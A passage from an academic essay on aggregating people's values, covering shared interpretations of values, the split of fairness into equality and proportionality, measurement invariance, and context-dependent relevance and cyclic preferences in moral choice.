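The opposite approach keeps one interpretation for everyone and lets only the weights differ between groups. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) call this common interpretation a grounding in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learns the grounding from people's comparisons, so nobody has to write the scores by hand.

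Each person compares pairs of possible courses of action, such as two ways of driving across a town. They say which one they prefer overall and which is better for each separate value, such as safety or comfort. The program then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall preferences and adjusting the common grounding and the groups' weights to fit the answers better. As it learns how each group would want to act, it gives people new questions about those actions.

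Asking about each value separately at least establishes what each value favours before the program estimates the weights. This helps with a problem in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' road simulation, where routes alone were not enough to tell whether a driver cared about speed or fuel.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the program ten times on each of two simulated societies. One had 15 firefighters, who held five different sets of weights on professionalism and on saving lives at all costs. The other had 28 drivers, who held 14 sets of weights on reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The measures that matter most for the shared-interpretation assumption are coherence and representativeness. Coherence is the average share of a person's comparisons under one value that the common grounding reproduces. Representativeness is the average share of a person's overall preferences that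 the grounding reproduces when combined with the weights of that person's group.

| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Representativeness | 0.968 | 0.908 |
| Coherence, by value | Professionalism 0.967, saving lives 0.951 | Destination 0.886, safety 0.883, comfort 0.748 |

These results are good, especially for the drivers, where about five groups represented 14 sets of weights. An existing method that does not look for groups did slightly worse on representativeness (0.922 and 0.890) and clearly worse on most of the coherence figures.

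However, the simulation gave every firefighter and every driver the same true grounding, so it shows that the program can recover a shared interpretation when there is one, not that people have one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a near-consensus on the meaning of values within human societies and in many areas of application, such as medicine. They add that without a common meaning, one could not compare people's value systems. That is a good reason to want a shared interpretation, but not evidence that it exists. Georgia and Denmark would be a hard case for the assumption of near-consensus if one took the survey's proxy at face value.

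Coherence could help test the assumption with real people. If one citizen thinks carrying a gun is better for security and another thinks leaving it at home is better, any common answer contradicts one of them, so coherence on that comparison cannot exceed 0.5. A city could see from a low figure, before calculating any consensus, that it was about to average opposite views.

Coherence can also be low because the program has not learned the grounding well enough. For this reason, coherence for comfort was only 0.748 among the simulated drivers, even though they agreed perfectly about comfort. With real people, the same figure could mean that they disagree about comfort or that the program needs more data. Directly comparing people's answers to identical questions would separate the two explanations. Neither the European survey nor the Dutch consultation asked how well each option served each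 value, so neither dataset can show whether the participants shared an interpretation.

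## Equality or proportionality: do people share an interpretation of fairness?

Support for a shared interpretation has to come from other research. Abia Alonso relies on an overview of moral foundations theory by the psychologist Jesse Graham and colleagues (2013) for the claim that people share core values but rank them differently. Fairness is a hard test for this claim because it was one of the theory's original values and researchers have since split it in two.

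Suppose two colleagues earn a joint bonus of €1,000, and one of them did 70% of the work. One thinks it is fair to take €500 each, while the other thinks a split of €700 and €300 is fair. Both care about fairness and may give it the same weight.

### How one moral foundation became two

According to moral foundations theory, people everywhere share a few kinds of moral intuition, which cultures build on in different ways. The original list had five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and lower on the other three. This looks like the difference in weights that Abia Alonso describes.

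But the questionnaire behind these results measured how strongly people endorse each foundation, not how they apply it. One fairness item asked how relevant it is to right and wrong "whether or not some people were treated differently from others". Both colleagues could answer that it is extremely relevant and get the same score, even though one objects to unequal pay and the other to equal pay for unequal work.

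Critics complained that the theory neglected concerns about inequality and about merit. In response, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, wrote a new questionnaire that replaces fairness with two foundations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Equality covers intuitions about "equal treatment and equal outcome for individuals", and proportionality covers intuitions about rewarding people according to their merit or contribution. The researchers started with 116 statements and narrowed them down over several rounds, in 25 populations altogether:

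| Participants | Where | Statements kept |
|---|---|---|
| 840 | United States, India | 90 |
| 971 | United States, India, Iran | 71 |
| 1,549 | United States, Ecuador, China | 50 |
| 3,902 | 19 further countries | 36 |
| 1,410 | Three populations, to compare the result with other measures | 36 |

The evidence for the split comes mainly from the 19 countries, with about 205 people in each. People who agreed that society would have fewer problems if everyone had the same income also tended to agree with the other statements about equality. Statements about proportionality, such as that harder-working people should end up with more money, formed a separate cluster. The correlation between a person's equality and proportionality scores averaged only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. It would be close to 1 if both scores measured the same concern, and close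 to −1 if equality and proportionality were opposite ends of a single scale.

These results fit Abia Alonso's proposal to give each meaning of fairness its own value. If equal shares of the bonus score 1 for equality and −0.6 for proportionality, and the 700/300 division scores −0.6 for equality and 1 for proportionality, then someone who gives each value half the weight scores both divisions at 0.2. With a single value called fairness, we could not distinguish this person, who is torn between the two values, from someone who thinks the choice hardly matters.

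Each of the new labels still covers more than one interpretation, so both could be split again. The definition of equality includes equal treatment, but all six statements that measure it are about equal money, rewards or resources. Someone who interprets equality as equal treatment by the courts could get a low score. The statements about proportionality mention hard work in some places and contribution in others, and these differ when somebody works hard but achieves little.

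The statement closest to the bonus example is that people who work together should share the rewards equally even if some worked harder. It was the weakest measure of equality. Its loading on equality, a measure of how closely a statement goes with a foundation, was 0.38, compared with more than 0.8 for the three strongest statements. It also loaded 0.26 on authority and −0.16 on proportionality. These loadings are what one would expect if people judge a particular action by several values at once. They also mean that researchers can't treat an opinion about an action as a direct measure of how someone interprets one value.

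Researchers' vocabulary is also ambiguous. In *All Things Being Equal*, Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019) found in two samples of 1,499 American adults that proportionality and equity were both distinct from the original foundations. Atari and colleagues avoid the word "equity" because psychologists have long used it to mean proportionality, while social justice movements now use it to mean equal outcomes across groups.

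According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, people on the left prioritize care and especially equality, while people on the left and right both value proportionality. With six foundations, much of the political dispute about fairness is therefore about how much weight to give equality. Abia Alonso wanted this pattern, but it depends on a list published ten years after the overview the dissertation cites.

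### Recognising a value in behaviour

Another way to study interpretations is to ask people for examples of behaviour they associate with a value, which psychologists call instantiations. For *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) collected instantiations from 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Each participant saw four of 23 values from Schwartz's theory and described situations in which each mattered, including who was there and what they did.

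Few examples were common within a country, let alone between countries. There were only 14 cases in which at least half of a country's participants gave the same example, seven in Brazil and seven in the United Kingdom. For equality, 14 of 25 Brazilians mentioned equal opportunities, but no example was given by half the participants in any other country. For protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, but only 3% of Indians did. However, the Indian participants wrote in English, and the researchers left India out of the next study because they found many of these answers hard to interpret.

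The examples that come to mind of people interpreting a value differently are closer to differences in which actions they think of first. People in a dry region may think of saving water sooner than people in Wales do, though both would agree that it protects the environment. A normative context already lists the actions, so it matters little who would have thought of them.

The second study, by Hanel and colleagues, is therefore more relevant. They gave 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom short descriptions of behaviour and asked which of six values each one promoted most. They counted a match only if significantly more people chose the intended value than chose any other answer. Brazilians matched 94 of 138 descriptions and Britons 110 of 137, and both groups chose the intended value for 86. For equality, Britons matched five of the six descriptions and Brazilians three. One of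 the largest differences was over living your own life and not following the crowd, which 83% of Britons linked to freedom and 84% of Brazilians to self-discipline.

So people in both countries can usually recognise which value an action serves, but a judgement function also scores how strongly the action serves it. Two people may both match recycling to environmental protection, although one would score it at 0.9 and the other, who doubts that it achieves much, at 0.1. The task also couldn't show whether an action counts against another value, and it provides no evidence about v−, the score for not acting.

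Hanel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Turkish people value equality as much as people in other European countries do, but endorse gender equality less strongly. In most of the other countries, people who value equality more also tend to endorse gender equality more, whereas in Turkey they endorse it slightly less. A lower weight on equality can't explain this reversal. Either people in Turkey interpret equality differently, or those who value it most also tend to hold other values that count against gender equality.

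### Measuring the same thing in every country

Survey researchers have a more formal way to check whether people in different groups understand questions alike, which they call measurement invariance. It starts from a model of how a person answers one question:

y = ν + λ · f + ε

Here y is the answer and f is how much the person cares about the value. The loading λ determines how much the answer rises with f, the intercept ν is the expected answer when f is zero, and ε is random error. Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance:

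| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which value | The general structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How a value relates to other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

Suppose a question about treating everyone equally has a loading of 0.8 in two countries, but an intercept of 4 in one and 4.5 in the other. It then has metric but not scalar invariance. People in the two countries who care equally about the value would give answers half a point apart, so the difference between the countries' averages would be misleading.

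Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested the European Social Survey's 21 questions about Schwartz's values on answers from 39,596 people in 20 countries. They had to merge the ten values into seven because people answered the questions about some neighbouring values too similarly. One merger combined universalism, which includes equal treatment for everyone in the world, with benevolence towards people one is close to. Metric invariance then held, scoring 0.91 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, but scalar invariance failed, scoring 0.82. In a comparison of just Denmark and Spain, they had to let five intercepts differ, including the one for the question about equal treatment.

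Davidov and colleagues conclude from the metric result that Europeans seem to understand the values, as the questions express them, in a similar way. Later researchers argued that requiring exactly equal intercepts is too strict, and developed an approximate test that allows small differences. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, applied both tests to the three questions about universalism. They used answers from 173,071 people, grouped by country and survey round into 90 groups (15 countries over six rounds). The exact test justified comparing the averages of 37 of these groups, and the approximate test justified comparing 73.

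A longer questionnaire also helps. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, used one that divides Schwartz's ten values into 19. Among about 3,000 people in eight countries, ten of the 19 values had exact scalar invariance and all 19 had approximate scalar invariance. The longer list separates personal from societal security, much as Abia Alonso proposes, but it puts equality, justice and protection for all people under a single value and has no separate value for proportionality. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, later tested a revised version on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

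Recent results are more mixed. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* analyses European Social Survey data from 374,565 people between 2002 and 2024. When the analysis ignored the year of the survey, value patterns were comparable across countries. But only 17 of the 35 countries that took part more than once had metric invariance over time, and the model fitted less well in later years. A city that wrote down its residents' interpretations might therefore need to recheck them after some years. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025), with 9,590 participants, found full invariance between men and women for four broad groups of values. Across age groups, the loadings were the same but the intercepts differed.

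Comparing cultures has been harder with moral foundations questionnaires. A review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, advises against using the original questionnaire to compare average scores between cultures. In the new one, Atari and colleagues found no differences between countries in the loadings for equality and proportionality. About 22% of the intercepts for equality and 11% of those for proportionality differed, both below the usual limit of 25%.

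Metric invariance is the closest of the three levels to a shared interpretation. In the dissertation's framework, a value contributes w · v(a) to the overall judgement of an action, so the weight w resembles f and the score v(a) resembles a loading. If surveys asked about particular actions, equal loadings would be fairly good evidence that two countries score those actions alike. But Schwartz's questions mostly describe general goals, so both colleagues could say they resemble someone who thinks everyone should have equal opportunities in life and still disagree about the bonus.

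These tests also compare groups, not individuals. If half the people in every country interpreted fairness as equality and the other half as proportionality, the countries would all look the same and the questionnaire could pass. A failed test doesn't necessarily mean that people interpret the value differently, because a poor translation or a habit of agreeing with interviewers can also change the intercepts.

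### Differences that people don't notice

People can differ widely over what ordinary words mean. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 Americans online and assigned each one an animal or politician. Someone assigned "finch", for example, saw 36 pairs of other animals and chose which animal in each pair was more similar to a finch. Participants answered each question twice and repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two different people agreed only 50% of the time on average.

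A program then grouped people who answered alike, taking into account how consistent their answers were. It found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 of each politician concept. In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or politician, and the program found similar numbers of groups. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

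In the first experiment, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They typically guessed about two thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80. Even when almost nobody shared their answer, most people thought they were in the majority.

Marti and colleagues didn't test moral words, so their results can't show how much people's judgement functions differ. Some of the disagreement may also be about the adjectives, since people can have the same idea of a seal but different standards for calling it graceful. Still, the guesses suggest that asking people whether they share an interpretation is a poor way to find out. If a city asked residents whether they all mean the same thing by fairness, many would probably say yes. It would learn more by asking each resident to score the same actions for fairness and comparing the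 answers.

Not all differences in meaning matter, either. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021) argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on concepts. The two colleagues might agree for years that stealing and breaking promises are unfair, and discover that they interpret fairness differently only when the bonus arrives. In a context that doesn't include dividing the bonus, they could count as sharing an interpretation.

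### One value or two

If the colleagues score both divisions for fairness and give opposite scores, they might be disagreeing about one value or using the same word for two different values. Under the dissertation's definition, they have two values simply because their judgement functions differ. Whether that is true of real disputes is a philosophical question.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people can reasonably argue forever about the proper use of some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice. Such a concept describes something people value, has several parts that they can rank differently, and can change with circumstances. Each side also knows that others contest its use of the concept. Fairness seems to fit this description, since equal shares and reward for work are both plausibly part of it.

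Gallie added that the rivals must all look back to an original example whose authority they accept, and that their competition should plausibly help to sustain or develop what that example achieved. He needed these conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a confusion between two concepts. It is hard to say what the original example of fair pay would be, so Gallie's account doesn't settle whether the colleagues have one concept or two.

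John Rawls offers a simpler reason to think they share one. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he distinguishes the concept of justice from particular conceptions of it. People who share the concept agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper balance between their competing claims. People with different conceptions disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary. Similarly, the colleagues may agree that a fair division makes no arbitrary distinctions but disagree about whether differences in work justify differences in pay.

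Ronald Dworkin uses this distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), with the example of a parent who tells their children not to treat others unfairly. The parent has some examples in mind, but doesn't mean only those. If a child later convinces the parent that something the parent had considered fair is unfair, the parent will accept that the instruction ruled it out all along. A pair of judgement functions can't represent this, because changing a score produces a different value. The pair describes how the parent interprets fairness at one time, but not what the parent was trying to interpret.

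#### Taking the word away

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposes a test for whether people are arguing only about a word. They stop using the word and see whether they can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. In an example he takes from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Without the word "round", they can agree that the man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel and is never behind it, and they have nothing left to argue about.

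The colleagues can try this with "fair". They agree that one division gives them equal amounts and that the other is proportional to their work. If they also agree on what to do, for example because their contract specifies equal shares, their dispute was only about a word. But if one says they ought to take equal shares and the other denies it, they still have a real disagreement. They could try to remove "ought" too, but Chalmers thinks some concepts may be so basic that no simpler words can replace them, and the moral "ought" is a plausible candidate.

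Chalmers also considers giving an ambiguous word subscripts, so that the colleagues would talk about fair₁ and fair₂. Abia Alonso does the same by splitting labels. In the dissertation's framework, any disagreement left after the split appears as a difference in weights. But the colleagues contradict each other when they say what they both ought to do, whereas two people can have different weights without contradiction.

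#### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that people can share the meaning of a moral word even if they apply it to different things. In several papers, including *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991), they adapt Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical composition. Putnam concluded that their word means something different from ours, so if we say "water is H₂O" and they say "water is not H₂O", we don't disagree.

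Horgan and Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to evaluate actions and decide what to do. Suppose that our use of these words tracks properties described by a consequentialist theory, which judges actions by their outcomes, while theirs tracks properties described by a non-consequentialist theory. The uses differ because people there feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. Horgan and Timmons think that if the two groups met, they would see themselves as disagreeing about morality, not as meaning different things by the same words. They use the case to argue against the theory that a moral word means whatever property regulates its use.

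The bonus dispute has the same structure. One colleague applies "fair" to equal amounts and the other to amounts that match the work, yet they seem to disagree about what is fair. If Horgan and Timmons are right, it would be a mistake to infer from different sets of scores that people mean different things by "fair."

Janice Dowell (2016) objects in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* that our intuitions are good evidence about what words mean only in a language we speak, and nobody speaks the language of Moral Twin Earth. This is a serious problem for the thought experiment but a less serious one for the colleagues, who speak the same language and can ask each other what they mean.

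#### Arguing about how to use a word

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell's reply is more useful to someone who wants to split the label. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), they argue that people can disagree when they use a word even if they mean different things by it. Each person may be using the word in a certain way to promote that usage, which Plunkett and Sundell call metalinguistic negotiation.

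One of their examples is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides can know everything about the horse's speed and victories. They may mean different things by "athlete", one including animals and the other not, but they still disagree about who belongs on a list of great athletes. The word is worth arguing about because people honour athletes. Calling a division unfair likewise puts pressure on people to change it. So the colleagues could mean different values by "fair" and still disagree about which value should have the word's authority.

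Plunkett and Sundell hold that arguing over a word can be a way to argue about what to do, and that speakers needn't be aware of how their disagreement works. This is their reply to the common objection that people who argue about fair pay think they are arguing about pay, not language. If Plunkett and Sundell are right, a disagreement about fairness doesn't show whether two people have one value in mind or two, so neither Moral Twin Earth nor the colleagues' apparent disagreement rules out splitting the label.

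### What splitting the label gains and hides

Splitting "fairness" into equality and proportionality has clear advantages for aggregation. Both colleagues can accept that equal shares are good for equality and bad for proportionality, so they share an interpretation of each value. Keeping each person's weights with that person's scores also protects unanimous decisions, as in the gun example.

But splitting doesn't resolve the dispute. If one colleague gives all their weight to equality and the other gives all theirs to proportionality, the consensus at p = 2 gives each value half. With the scores above, both divisions then score 0.2, which doesn't help them choose. The calculation also averages their positions as if they were preferences, although each may think the other is mistaken.

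The word "fairness" is no longer on the list of values. This matters if the company has promised fair pay, because somebody must still decide whether that means equality, proportionality or some combination. The split may also change which arguments can have an effect. Someone might argue that the first colleague did more work only because the second had been given the harder clients. With a single value of fairness, this could lead a person to change their score for the 700/300 division. If proportionality means matching pay to the amount of work, the score stays the same, and the argument can affect only the weights or lead to another split.

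Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality can also change how much fairness counts overall. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found that people tend to give an attribute more total weight when it is divided into parts. Two colleagues who would each have given fairness a weight of 0.4 might give equality and proportionality 0.3 each, leaving less for everything else, although they care no more about fairness than before.

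Osman and d'Inverno's diagrams suggest a way to keep some of this information. A context could record equality and proportionality as two branches of fairness, each with its own scores. The colleagues could then decide how much fairness matters before dividing that weight between the branches, and readers would know that the two values are competing interpretations of fairness.

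## The last apple: when the available actions change what matters

When the city added cycling to the commuters' context, the consensus weights changed but the list of values stayed the same. Under the dissertation's definition, the list of values can change too. A context includes its list of actions, so adding or removing an action creates a new context, in which different values may be relevant.

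In the best-known example, a dinner guest would like an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the basket. If there had been two, the guest would have taken one. This breaks the usual rules of consistent choice, because a person who prefers nothing to an apple shouldn't switch to that apple just because another one appears. Yet the guest seems sensible. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

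Sen returned to the subject in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), with the example of a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host assigned them the most comfortable chair but won't rush to take it. Here the available chairs stay the same, but it matters who chooses.

New options can also matter because of what people learn from them. In an older example, from the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a restaurant customer orders chicken when the only other dish is steak, but orders steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. The customer infers that a restaurant serving frog's legs probably has a cook who can prepare a good steak. This changes the customer's beliefs about the steak but not their values. Sen's guest learns nothing new about apples, so that example is better evidence that the available actions can affect which values are relevant.

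### What matters and how it matters

*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) proposes that a person's preferences depend on the reasons that motivate them and on a "weighing relation" between combinations of reasons. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) applies the same idea to moral theories. It describes a moral theory using a relevance function N, which gives the set of properties that matter in each context K, and a weighing relation ⊵, which ranks sets of properties against each other.

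To find out what an agent may do, one takes each available option, ignores every property that isn't relevant in the context, and compares what is left. An option is permissible if its relevant properties rank at least as high as those of every available option:

R(K) = {x available in K : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y available in K}

Here N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K. For a utilitarian, the relevant properties are always amounts of total welfare, and a total of 15 ranks above a total of 10. In a normative context, the set V takes the place of the relevance function, and the weights and scores take the place of the weighing relation.

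Some properties belong to an option wherever it appears. A vegetarian dish is vegetarian on any menu. Others depend on the alternatives, since a dish can be the most calorific on one menu and not on another. So the context can make a difference in two ways: it can change which properties matter, or it can change which options have them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, illustrate this with four guests and a basket of fruit in different sizes:

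| | The same properties always matter | Different properties matter in different contexts |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the fruit itself matters** | Bonnie always takes a largest fruit | Coco takes any fruit, unless there is chocolate-covered fruit in the basket, which makes him hungry for a largest one |
| **The rest of the basket matters too** | Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and otherwise wants a large one | William behaves like Pauline, unless the smell of chocolate makes him as greedy as Bonnie |

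Pauline is much like Sen's guest, but she always cares about the same thing, politeness. Taking an apple is polite when there are two and impolite when there is only one.

Dietrich and List call a moral theory universalist if the same properties matter in every context, and relativist if they vary. A universalist theory's verdicts can still depend on which options are available. One of their examples is a version of utilitarianism that permits any option with at least 80% of the welfare of every alternative. If the options produce 100 and 85 units of welfare, both are permissible. Adding an option that produces 110 raises the threshold to 88, so the option with 85 is no longer permissible. The only property that matters in both cases is whether an option meets the threshold. A relativist theory might count welfare in some contexts and people's entitlements in others. Communitarians sometimes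 hold such theories because they think social practices determine what is relevant.

### Two explanations of the same guest

The guest's behaviour fits either kind of theory. Suppose that taking an apple scores 0.5 for enjoyment and that taking nothing scores 0 for every value. On the universalist explanation, the guest always gives enjoyment a weight of 0.6 and politeness a weight of 0.4. Taking an apple scores 0 for politeness when there are two and −1 when there is one. On the relativist explanation, politeness is not on the list of values until the last apple:

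| | Two apples | One apple |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness always matters | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.10 |
| Politeness matters only for the last apple | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.10 |

Under both explanations, the guest takes an apple when the basket holds two but not when it holds only one. This agreement follows from a general result that Dietrich and List prove. Whenever their framework can represent a theory's verdicts, it can do so with a fixed set of relevant properties, though some of those properties may depend on the context, as politeness does.

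So no list of right and wrong actions can confirm or refute the claim that relevance varies with the context, because the claim is about why actions are right. It is less alarming than it sounds, since anyone who dislikes it can get the same verdicts without it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly remarks that menu dependence doesn't need the added flexibility of the 2013 model. The choice still matters for data collection, because a city that asks its residents about politeness only when one apple is left will never find out whether they care about it the rest of the time.

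Dietrich and List put one limit on how relevance can vary. If two contexts have the same context properties, such as the options on offer, the same things must matter in both. Welfare can't matter on Monday and entitlements on Tuesday unless the two days differ in some context property. The dissertation's definition has no such rule, since it lets any list of values go with any list of actions.

The limit is weak because any difference between contexts satisfies it. The smell of chocolate is such a difference, so Coco and William satisfy the rule, though neither has a good reason to change what he cares about. Dietrich and List suggest that many framing effects work this way. People make different choices about a health programme depending on whether they hear how many lives will be saved or how many will be lost, even when the numbers are equivalent. A moral theory that lets relevance vary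 therefore also needs an account of which differences justify the variation.

### A cycle of three holidays

The main formal objection to varying relevance is that it permits circular preferences. The philosopher John Broome gives an example in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly when he could be climbing.

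In the terms of a normative context, enjoyment is the only value that counts between home and Rome, safety the only one between Rome and the mountains, and courage the only one between the mountains and home. These scores produce the cycle:

| | Enjoyment | Safety | Courage | Overall, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.03 |
| Rome | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mountains | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.07 |

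Home scores higher than Rome on enjoyment (0.4 vs. −0.1), Rome scores higher than the mountains on safety (0.4 vs. −0.5), and the mountains score higher than home on courage (0.8 vs. −1).

If Maurice used all three values every time, with equal weights, he would have the overall judgements in the last column. Rome would then beat the mountains, the mountains would beat home, and Rome would also beat home. Other fixed weights might change the order, but none could produce a cycle. Each option has a single overall judgement J, and the three differences always cancel:

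(J(home) − J(Rome)) + (J(Rome) − J(mountains)) + (J(mountains) − J(home)) = 0

A cycle requires all three differences to be positive, and positive numbers can't add up to zero. When a different value counts in each comparison, the differences are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.8, and they don't have to add up to zero. Changing the weights between contexts would have the same effect as changing the list of values, because a value with a weight of 0 doesn't affect the comparison.

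The cycle arises only across contexts. Within any one context, every option has one overall judgement, so there is always a best option or a tie for best. If Maurice can choose among all three holidays, and all three values are relevant to that choice, he should go to Rome. The objection is therefore that his answers to three separate questions don't fit together, not that a normative context can leave him without an answer.

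### Temkin's defence of cycles

The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks that such answers might all be correct. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), he contrasts two views of what makes one outcome better than another. On the internal aspects view, how good an outcome is depends only on that outcome, so goodness works like height. If a is better than b and b is better than c, then a must be better than c. On the essentially comparative view, which factors are relevant to an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. So even if a is better than b and b is better than c, we have no reason to expect a to be better than c.

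Temkin's main evidence comes from long series of small steps. Most people would rather suffer a severe pain for a given time than a slightly milder pain for two or three times as long. Repeating this trade leads from years of torture to a very long life with an extra mosquito bite every month. Each step seems to make things worse, so the mosquito bites should be worse than the torture, which almost nobody believes. On Temkin's view, duration can make up for intensity when two pains are similar, but not when one is torture and the other is an itch.

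Dietrich and List discuss an example from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A planner can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose these produce 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units of welfare respectively. Judged by total welfare, the planner should help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000. But letting somebody die to spare others a very slight impairment seems disrespectful, so the planner should help the one rather than the billions.

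Temkin would see a cycle in which each option is worse than another. Dietrich and List show that the same judgements fit a ranking without cycles. They add a property, disrespect, which an option has if somebody loses far more from it than anyone would lose from some available alternative. In the example, helping the billions has this property only when curing the one is also possible. All three judgements follow if any option without disrespect ranks above any option with it, and otherwise more welfare is better.

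It also settles what to do when all three options are available. Helping the billions is disrespectful, and helping the 10,000 produces more welfare than curing the one young person, so the planner should help the 10,000. If the cure then becomes impossible, the planner should switch to helping the billions, even though the planner wasn't going to choose the cure anyway. People who find that switch absurd have a reason to doubt one of the original judgements. If the weighing relation were cyclic instead, each option would be outweighed by another, so none would be permissible.

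This way of removing cycles has limits if one can't add properties freely. Dietrich and List describe a theory with three options, x, y and z, on which y is wrong whenever x is available and everything else is always permissible. So x beats y, but both tie with z. If ties were transitive, x and y would have to tie as well. The only way to restore transitivity is to find a further property that explains the pattern. Dietrich and List are unsure whether many plausible moral theories have this structure.

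Broome rejects cycles of betterness for a different reason. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), he argues that "better than" is a comparative like "taller than", and that comparatives are transitive because of what they mean. If he is right, Temkin's examples show that some of our judgements are false, not that betterness is cyclical. Different values could still be relevant in different contexts, but the resulting judgements wouldn't be about which holiday or which rescue is better overall.

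### The money pump

A more practical objection is that people with cyclical preferences will pay to end up where they started. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes put forward this argument, now known as the money pump, in 1955. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for the mountains. He prefers Rome, so he pays a travel agent €1 to exchange it. He prefers staying at home to Rome, so he pays another €1 to cancel. But he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home rather than go to the mountains, so he pays a third €1 for a mountain ticket, which leaves him with what he had at the start, minus €3.

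One reply is that Maurice could foresee this. Suppose the agent will stop making offers as soon as he refuses one. If Maurice gives up Rome, he will end up in the mountains and €3 poorer, and he would rather go to Rome and be €1 poorer. So he exchanges his first ticket, keeps the second, and pays only €1 for a holiday he prefers.

Włodek Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that this isn't enough if the agent keeps coming back. Suppose the agent will make three offers whatever Maurice does, each time proposing the holiday Maurice prefers to the one he has. Maurice will accept the last offer, since nothing comes after it. If he has Rome when the second offer arrives, he can accept home and then swap it for the mountains, or refuse and swap Rome for home at the last offer. He prefers the mountains to home, so he accepts, and the same reasoning applies whichever ticket he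 has. At the first offer, he can therefore predict that accepting will bring him back to the mountains for €3, and that refusing will leave him at home for €2. He accepts, even though he foresees losing €3, because he prefers the mountains to home and thinks that avoiding cowardice is worth an extra €1.

Someone who thinks relevance depends on the context has another reply. The agent treats each exchange as a new choice between two holidays, but over the afternoon Maurice can get any of the three. If they all count as available, he is in the context with three options, where Rome comes first. He pays €1 for Rome and then refuses any further exchange. This reply works, but only if something determines when a series of offers is one context and when it is several. An agent who could persuade Maurice to forget the earlier options could still take his money.

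One can also accept that cyclic rankings are expensive but deny that they are mistaken, just as honesty is no less a virtue when it costs people money. This reply is stronger for Temkin, who is asking which outcomes are better, than for a city that has to spend a budget. A council that replaces its bike lanes with bus lanes, its bus lanes with parking and its parking with bike lanes has wasted public money, even if it had good reasons at each step.

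### Overruling everybody because of the context

Context can also affect how much each point of view counts. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) studies an AI system that is uncertain which ethical theory to follow. The system has a credence in each theory, which acts as a weight and may represent the share of people who support the theory. Szabo and Modgil argue that these credences should depend on the situation, because some theories are harder to apply well than others. For example, a machine with little time or computing power can follow a simple rule but may be bad at predicting consequences.

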